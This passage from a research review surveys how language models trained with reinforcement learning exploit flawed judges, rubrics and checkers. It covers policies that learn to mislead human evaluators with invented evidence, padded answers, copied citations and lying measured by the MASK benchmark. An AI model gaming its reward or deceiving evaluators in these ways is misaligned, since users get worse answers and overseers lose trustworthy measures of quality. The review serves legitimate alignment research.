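The judge also has to be able to find the answer. Zhou shows this with programming problems, where a judge picked the best of 16 programs and the policy wasn't trained. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters overstated the pass rate of the programs it chose by 0.59. Only 29% of them passed the real tests, compared with 27% of the programs it didn't choose. When it had to sketch its own solution first, the gap widened to 0.64, because its solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, sketching a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23,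 which is still large. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For the same set of programs, a Llama judge understated the pass rate by 0.11 under strict instructions and overstated it by 0.72 under lenient ones.

The impressive result depends on an odd situation. The policy was right 20% of the time because it had to answer without reasoning, while the same model, working as a solver, was right 93% of the time. The committing judge in effect wrote an answer key that was 93% correct, and a developer with such a key could train on it directly. The result is still useful because it shows that the ordinary judge could have produced that key but didn't. The method offers little help with questions the judge can't solve, and over a longer run the policy might also learn the specific wrong answers that the judge agrees with.

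### Misled human evaluators

Before these experiments with model judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar effect on people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the policy on its scores.

In one task, the policy answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for this task, one that imitated ratings of such arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to assess a program and could write their own tests. The reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest available tests, which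 resembled the simple tests students tended to write.

Before and after training, the evaluators accepted these shares of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests.

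Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found two serious problems with the story task. The training program had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model never received the story. Under those conditions, the policy could learn to produce little except persuasive arguments.

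Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the policy exploiting its reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the exploitation also depends on something else, perhaps the change of model. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings. They also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, though in only about a third of cases.

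In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say the missing story was realistic because evaluators with little time can't check a long text either. They add that many developers shorten their inputs. That is a reasonable argument for studying such a setting, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits. The human results still show that people accepted more of this policy's wrong answers, but those results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. Other researchers continue to rely on the paper. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) asks whether training encourages answers that look well sourced but aren't, and calls the 2024 paper's finding the closest earlier result to that question.

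Zhou's judge, by contrast, had all the information it needed and could solve most of the problems, so a missing text can't explain its failure, although Zhou's policy, too, could rarely be right.

### Which errors a model exploits

Not every fault in a checker leads to this kind of exploitation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) began with an exact checker and damaged it in seven ways. Their model had to explain the decisions of small programs that allow or block an action. Each program uses up to ten features of a request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

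The exact checker gives each explanation an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites). If three features are enough to determine a decision and the model cites those three plus five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and its F1 score is 0.55.

A 4-billion-parameter model started with a true score of 0.731. The exact checker scored every answer during training, but the model received its reward from one of the damaged versions. Two numbers in a cell are separate runs:

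| Fault in the checker | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Accepts any features sufficient to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
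| Can't tell certain related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit the two checkers that ignored irrelevant features by citing more features. In one run, the average number cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The sufficiency checker gave a score of 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score fell to 0.667. Harder cases would not have exposed this, because a list of all ten features is enough to determine every decision. The checker needed another condition, as it did with the program that returned an empty list.

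Random misreading did as much harm at the higher rates, but it was easier to notice because the reported score was lower than the true one. Even a 15% error rate on each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations.

The checker that looked only at the decision failed in a different way. The model almost always gave the right decision, so nearly every explanation earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Hillis's networks had the same problem when they all passed their tests. Harder cases might have restored some differences between the scores, but the checker still wouldn't have rewarded good reasons.

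Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each checker would give the higher score to the worse of two explanations. The estimate was 50% for the checker that looked only at the decision, 21% for the one that accepted any sufficient list, and 3% for one of the versions that confused related features. That version did little damage. A checker can therefore score inaccurately without misleading the model, provided it still ranks the answers correctly. For a given amount of misranking, checkers that scored too high did more harm than those that scored too low.

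That pattern recurred in further experiments with different software and a second model, but its size varied. The sufficiency checker lowered the score by 0.218 points in the original runs and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten others. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, though it was used in only one run. This need not contradict Zhou, whose judge had to decide what was true. Here the judge only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and the exact program still determined which ones were relevant.

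### Training with occasional audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models mathematically how a policy learns from a checker that wrongly accepts a fixed set of answers. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward. The paper assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If p is the share of answers the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

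Suppose the checker accepts 60% of the answers and 30% of those are wrong. Then 42% of all answers are correct. After a little training, it accepts 62%, but 34% of those are wrong, so only 40.9% of all answers are correct. The reward has risen, but the policy has become worse. In general, if p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, accuracy falls when p times the increase in q exceeds (1 − q) times the increase in p. Here, the two products are 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024 and 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014.

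Whether q grows depends on how the policy represents its answers. Let g, h and n be the changes to the policy's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, false passes and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that q grows when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour false passes over correct answers. When it is negative, learning the task works against the false passes. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false passes can lead to more false passes. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

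A positive J is not enough here. With no false alarms, J is above zero unless the checker accepts every wrong answer. False passes are random in Rad and colleagues' theory, but in Moya and colleagues' model certain wrong answers earn the full reward every time, even when J is positive.

They also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone. Imagine two tasks with the same checker, where all the accepted answers are right in one task and some are wrong in the other. The policy learns only from the checker's verdicts, so both tasks produce the same answers, rewards and parameter changes, and no analysis of those records can tell the tasks apart. The proof covers only a developer who knows nothing else about the task. Someone who reads an answer and sees that a sum is wrong is using information from outside the record.

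An audit adds such information deliberately, by checking whether an accepted answer is correct. The method of Moya and colleagues pushes the policy away from the errors that audits find, after removing any part of that push that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the same number of answers pass and fewer of them are wrong, more must be right. The guarantee requires the audits to cover all the false passes the policy produces, though the method did well in experiments where they covered fewer.

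An experiment tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint produced a false pass. With ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits covered a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Auditing all of them raised this to 97.2%.

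The small loss from skipping three quarters of the audits is encouraging, but the task made generalisation easy because there was one obvious way to cheat. Discouraging it in some answers would discourage it in the others. A policy with hundreds of different false passes might need many more audits, and a quarter was the lowest audit rate tested. Audits also take a lot of resources. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robots, found that verdicts that took fewer resources and came more often were generally less trustworthy.

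Moya and colleagues chose the answers to audit at random. An evaluator that changes with the system it tests could instead look for the accepted answers most likely to be wrong, and be rewarded only when the audit confirmed an error. That would restore the division of labour in Hillis's experiment, but only for as many answers as someone could check.

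## Helpfulness scored by rubrics that change during training

A judge that works out its own answer before grading needs a question with one right answer, and requests for help rarely have one. Developers who train models to be helpful often use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a four-year-old's fever. A rubric might give 8 points for explaining when to get urgent help, 6 for basing any dose on the child's weight and 4 for plain language, and subtract 9 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that explains in plain language when to get urgent help but ignores the child's weight scores 12 of 18 possible points, or 0.67. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 3 points, or 0.17.

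The rubric replaces one vague question with several narrower ones, and anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But the score can still be wrong for two reasons. The judge may misapply a criterion, for example by accepting "fevers can be serious" as advice on when to get urgent help. A better judge can fix this. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to an answer that also recommends an ice bath, because the rubric doesn't mention ice baths. In that case, the rubric itself needs to be improved.

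### When the judge misapplies a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either medical or science questions, running the training for each subject once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

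Under the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated what share of those credits all three panel members rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge.

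Some of this rise could happen without any exploitation. Once real improvements become rare, more of the new credits will come from borderline verdicts flipping by chance from no to yes, just as false alarms came to dominate the reports in the thousand-test example. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse later in training on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

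The judges also made the same kinds of error repeatedly, which makes the errors easier for a policy to learn. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated, or a claim without its required explanation. In 29%, the answer was only on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

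The remaining disagreements between the strong judge and the panel are harder to interpret because, on a separate set of answers, the strong judge matched the grades of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel may therefore have rejected some credits that the answers deserved.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly by deleting the evidence. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

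Fan and Yoon tested how much credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore mattered, but much less than it should have. Incomplete deletions could explain some of the retained credit, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

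### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
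|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The longer answers met more of the rubrics' criteria but also contained more false claims.

The rubrics encouraged long answers. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion points that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance points it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance in points is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain but can't anticipate everything that might spoil it.

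Overall ratings still fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, they fell by 0.95 under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65. On HealthBench questions, the strong judge's model raised its score against the physicians' criteria by almost half, but its overall rating fell slightly, by 0.24, so the higher score is weaker evidence of better answers than it first appears.

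The panel's ratings without a rubric aren't neutral either. Its instructions were to score conciseness separately and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Most doctors would probably agree with that ranking, but a different instruction could have produced a smaller fall. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, and they describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the longer answers as a correlation.

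### Dropping criteria at random

A changing rubric might help because it adds criteria for whatever the policy has started to do wrong, or only because the criteria vary. Hillis's paper left the second possibility open for sorting networks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it for rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they removed a random part of every rubric and scored all the answers to a question on the remaining criteria. The criteria varied but didn't adapt to the policy, and no rubric gained new ones.

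On average, dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers the reward favours. For one answer, let δₖ be its verdict on criterion k minus the average verdict for all answers to the question, and let wₖ be the criterion's points. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the average is u = Σ wₖδₖ. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the average lead becomes (1 − f)u, and its variance is

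f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 3 and the second's about 1.2. A trick that satisfies one valuable criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward than an answer that is better in many small ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

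GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to other questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores, as percentages, for an 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
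| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout still helped when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data. Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more, since the model could otherwise still earn reward for the same trick through a near-duplicate criterion.

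This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that tests that change need reliable verdicts. The training judge was poor and kept making the same errors, yet varying the criteria led to improvements that a stronger judge could detect. However, the best scores with and without dropout were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained nearly as much without dropout.

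Finding that moment usually requires a better judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe a signal that doesn't need one. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed as the policy learned to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In the runs with a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training reward kept rising.

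Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ most. It was the worst of their medical runs, with a late average of 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when they left the rubric unchanged. They suggest that the answers may differ most on the criteria the policy is just learning to exploit. This was only one run, but it is a reason for caution about any evaluator rewarded for telling answers apart.

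### A rubric writer that learns

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains such an evaluator. Two models start from the same base. One, the policy, answers health questions, and the other writes rubrics for grading the answers. For each question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer writes four rubrics, each with about ten criteria. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, applies every rubric to every answer. The scores form a table, where Sᵢⱼ is the score for answer i (row) under rubric j (column). The policy's reward for an answer is the average of its row. Both models then update, and the process repeats with new questions.

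The rubric writer's reward is the average of four parts:

1. Spread is the standard deviation of the four scores in the rubric's column. It is zero if all the answers score the same.
2. Diversity measures how much the criteria within a rubric differ in meaning, so that the writer doesn't repeat one criterion in other words.
3. Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the rubric resembles the one that physicians wrote for the same question.
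4. Constructiveness measures whether the rubric helps. The policy revises its answers with the rubric in view, and the reward is the average improvement under the physicians' rubric.

The rubric writer is closer to Cartlidge's gentler parasites than to Hillis's, because it gets no reward for a rubric that every answer fails. If a rubric has one criterion and a share p of the answers meet it, the spread in scores is √(p(1 − p)), which is zero when no answer meets the criterion and highest when half do.

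Hillis's parasites determined which lists had to be sorted, but they couldn't change what it means for a list to be in order. The rubric writer sets the standard for a good answer, and the spread reward doesn't depend on whether that standard is right. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the child's fever, there are four possible rubrics with one criterion each, and the judge makes no mistakes.

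| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to get urgent help | 3 of 4 | 0.43 |
| Leaves out when to get urgent help | 1 of 4 | 0.43 |
| Uses a numbered list | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The irrelevant criterion gets the highest reward. The warning against aspirin gets none, though the policy might start recommending aspirin if no criterion discouraged it. A criterion and its opposite have exactly the same spread, so rewarding spread can't teach the writer which to use.

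Something like this happened in one of the training rubrics that Ding and colleagues print as examples. The question asks for urgent warning signs in a severe throat swelling. The rubric deducts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor (a harsh noise when breathing) and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Both criteria appear to be negative by mistake. Other criteria in the rubric reward very similar content, so the damage may have been small. One example can't show how often this occurred.

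Alignment and constructiveness can correct the problem because they compare the rubric or its effects with what physicians wrote, which brings outside information about helpfulness into the writer's reward. Diversity doesn't correct it, because it rewards a criterion about numbered lists simply for differing from one about urgent help.

### Without the physicians' criteria

Ding and colleagues also trained a version that never uses the physicians' rubrics. It drops the alignment reward and measures constructiveness by improvement under the writer's own rubric. In the fever example, two of the four answers lack a numbered list. Adding the lists is easy and raises the average score by 0.50. Only one answer fails to say when to get urgent help, so fixing it raises the average by at most 0.25. The irrelevant list criterion therefore scores higher than the urgent-help criterion on constructiveness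 as well as on spread.

They tested both versions with a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. HealthBench and RaR-Medicine contain medical questions, and each answer's score is the percentage of available points it earns. MT-Bench contains general questions, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the first-round score. The FollowBench score is the percentage of instructions for which the model meets every constraint. All the training used HealthBench questions.

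| Model | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.48 | 56.04 | 7.82 | 47.76 |
| After fine-tuning on another model's answers | 23.75 | 45.67 | 7.50 | 38.76 |
| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics with physician rubrics as anchor | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| EvoRubrics without them | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

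On HealthBench, the version without physician rubrics achieved most of the anchored version's gain. On the other three benchmarks, it scored well below the untrained model, while the anchored version improved on two and dropped slightly on the third.

Much of the fall came before any rubrics were used. Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on answers by DeepSeek-R1, and this alone lowered its RaR-Medicine score from 56.04 to 45.67 and its FollowBench score from 47.76 to 38.76. Training the fine-tuned model on unanchored rubrics lowered these scores further, to 41.70 and 34.47, and cut the MT-Bench score by almost a point. Training it on anchored rubrics instead raised the RaR-Medicine and FollowBench scores by about 19 points each, more than recovering the losses from fine-tuning.

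The fixed physician rubrics had the best source of information, but they did about as badly outside HealthBench as the unanchored version. In this experiment, neither good criteria nor a changing rubric writer was enough alone, but the two together worked well. This is some of the best evidence for using evaluators that change during training when the target is fuzzy.

It isn't clear why the fixed rubrics did so badly. Ding and colleagues argue that a policy gradually exhausts a fixed rubric, but each question had its own rubric and training took a single pass through the data, so the policy never returned to the same rubric. Model-written rubrics may be easier for the policy to learn from. When Ding and colleagues kept the rubric writer frozen, its rubrics still worked better than the physicians' rubrics, though not as well as the full method.

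Each result in these comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors would also score higher in testing. The fixed rubrics used the same judge, so this can't easily explain why EvoRubrics beat them, but it makes the size of the gains less certain.

In the unanchored version, the evaluator and the policy could converge on the same shortcuts, a risk that Wang, Tian and colleagues raise in their survey. Ding and colleagues mention this risk for their own method, particularly because its two models share a base model.

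The fever example suggests how this could happen. The policy adds numbered lists because the rubric rewards them, and the writer keeps rewarding lists because they are easy to add. Once every answer has one, the spread falls to zero and the writer has to reward another feature, such as headings or a closing summary. Both models can keep earning rewards without the advice improving. Changing the criteria does not prevent this, because the writer can always switch to another, equally irrelevant one.

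The unanchored results are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Training on fixed physician rubrics caused similar losses without a rubric writer, so the policy may just have specialised too narrowly in HealthBench. Reading the later rubrics, or asking doctors to grade the answers, would help settle the question.

### A judge that keeps learning

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge itself. It has a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The challenger is a parasite because it earns more reward when the solver's answers score badly, but it loses reward for repetitive or badly formatted tasks. In each round, the challenger trains first, then the solver, then the judge.

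If the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its existing mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers and assume in advance which is better:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer assembled from the solver's work on smaller parts of a task should beat the solver's answer to the whole task in one go.

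These assumptions were checked by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the first assumption in 87.9% of cases at the start, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. It agreed with the second assumption in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, but agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

They compared the full system with one whose judge stayed frozen while the challenger and solver kept changing. The scores are averages over two groups of benchmarks. One covers reasoning and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers, and the other covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing:

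| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Learning judge, first kind of pair only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Learning judge, second kind of pair only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Learning judge, both kinds | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The system with the frozen judge achieved about four fifths of the total gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. The two systems improved together for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off while the one with the updated judge kept improving until the tenth. The tests changed in both systems, so the difference came from updating the judge.

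Chu and colleagues conclude that after three rounds the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. Another explanation is that the learning judge's lessons became reliable at that point. In the first round, the two assumptions were right only about 55% of the time on average, and the learning judge brought no clear advantage. Its advantage began to appear at about the time the second assumption became right more often than wrong. Both explanations may be true, and the second fits the claim that an evaluator needs reliable information about what is better.

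An assembled answer is probably longer than one written in one go, so the judge may also have learned to prefer length. That preference could inflate scores on open-ended benchmarks, which rely on model judges. It can't easily explain the gain on mathematics problems, where the answer key is fixed and a longer solution doesn't raise the score.

Only J-Zero's training loop runs without outside data, despite the phrase "from Zero Data" in the title. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers had trained on a large collection of preferences with human help. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. The two assumptions about which answer is better are also outside information, drawn from the researchers' understanding of how each answer was produced. J-Zero shows that a judge already trained on labels can usefully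 learn without new ones, but it leaves open whether a judge could start without any.

### Criteria written from search results

*J-Zero*'s judge received most of its outside information before training began. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) adds outside information throughout training. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers research questions by searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long answer with citations.

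Before training, the rubric writer, GPT-4.1, searches for documents on each question and uses them to write a permanent set of criteria. During training, it reads several of the policy's answers to the same question, along with the documents the policy found, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful facts that one answer contains and the others lack. Others penalise bad habits that have appeared in the answers, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes a citation look perfectly accurate. A fixed rubric is unlikely to include a criterion against this copying, but GPT-4.1 can add one when it sees the copying in the answers.

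To keep the list short, the system discards any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those on which scores vary the most. The same rule favoured the numbered list in the fever example. It should be less harmful here because the new criteria come from documents and from comparisons between real answers, and because the permanent criteria are kept however little their scores vary.

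Shao and colleagues tested how much the search contributed by training with three kinds of fixed rubric. The average score on four benchmarks started at 54.7. After 500 steps, it was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. The search therefore added about one point over a model's memory, and training without it raised the score by less than one point.

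Adding the changing criteria to the search-based ones raised the average by up to two more points, and the gap widened during training. This is a modest part of the total improvement. In the main experiment, this training raised the fine-tuned model's average from 53.9 to 65.6. But the benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, separate from the training rubrics, so the gain is not just a higher score from the system's own evaluator.

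The improvement doesn't require a stronger evaluator. Shao and colleagues replaced both the rubric writer and the judge with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started. After 1,000 steps the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models filled those roles. A weak evaluator can still be useful if it can look things up and compare several answers, since both give it information that the policy lacked when it wrote any one of them.

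A search result can be wrong, and a criterion based on it can reward the same error. But the policy can't rewrite the documents, so they put some limit on how far the policy and the rubric writer can drift together. The documents provide less evidence about whether an answer is too long or suits the person who asked, so for those qualities the system relies on the judge's preferences, as the other methods do.

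Fan and Yoon are more cautious and let the rubric change only in wording and emphasis. *MetaRubric* gives a criterion the lowest of three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. An answer that never asks where the patient lives should then get nothing for that criterion, even if the judge's other scores are high. After each stage of training, the system moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outranking an essential one.

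It may also rewrite an unclear criterion, such as by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts the change only if the judge's verdicts agree better with reference judgments on separate cases and a review finds that the requirement's meaning is unchanged. The policy's answers can therefore show where a criterion is ambiguous without changing what it requires.

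Models trained with this method scored 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, than models trained with a fixed judge. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the gain was 2.46 to 3.19 points. The method also trains on altered versions of each question and rewards facts that a second model can recover from the answer, so these overall gains don't show how much the changing rubric contributed.

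## Honesty, when only some claims can be checked

A rubric can list honesty as a criterion, but a judge may have no way to apply it, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose two colleagues each tell a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays, when it is closed. The first has misremembered the opening hours, while the second knows them and is lying to get the visitor out of the office. The visitor can go to the museum and find that both statements were false, but that won't show which colleague lied.

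Honesty concerns whether what someone says matches what they believe, and accuracy concerns whether what they believe matches the facts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write S for a model's statement, B for its belief and T for the truth. A model is inaccurate if B ≠ T. It lies if S ≠ B and it intends someone to accept S as true. The first colleague is therefore inaccurate but honest.

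A checker that sees only S and T must give both colleagues the same verdict. Reporting a failure would be a false alarm for the first colleague, and accepting the sentence would be a false pass for the second. Knowing the museum's opening hours perfectly would not help, because the checker still could not see B.

It is also hard to say what a language model believes. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares such a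 reflex to the deception of a stick insect, which does not require beliefs about twigs. Telling these cases apart is a form of lie detection, so any attempt to label lies for testing a lie detector is partly circular.

### What a parasite would find instead

A parasite rewarded for exposing dishonesty would have to be rewarded for something the checker can detect. If the checker tests for falsehoods, the parasite will ask obscure questions that the host gets wrong. The host can then improve by learning the answers, which makes it more accurate but no more honest.

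Ren and colleagues found that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions as training compute increases. In more than 1,500 test cases, they gave a model a reason to make a false claim, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from one. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. A second model extracted the claim from each reply, and a program compared the claims. Among ten well-known models of the time, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The automatic verdicts matched hand labelling in 86.4% of a sample of 150, so small differences between models mean little, but the two correlations are far apart.

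A checker could look for suspicious wording instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise lies from compressed counts of the word fragments in the question and the reply. These classifiers can learn which words tend to accompany lies, and the paper also tests them on other kinds of lie in case they have learned to recognise only one kind. But if a model were rewarded based on a classifier's score, it could avoid those words and keep lying.

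The checker can still look for contradictions, which are at least evidence that something is wrong. For some claims, it can require proof, so it doesn't need to determine whether the system believes them.

### Claims that come with certificates

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call such proof a certificate. Their opening example is a model that must say whether a Python function is correct. If it says "buggy", it has to supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a computer can confirm by running the function. If it says "correct", it has no comparable proof, for the same reason that Hillis's parasites could expose a faulty sorting network but not certify a good one.

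The model receives a reward of r for a counterexample that works, nothing for one that doesn't, and b for answering "correct", which the checker accepts without testing. On a buggy program, "correct" is false but always earns b. Attempting a counterexample earns pr on average, where p is the model's success rate.

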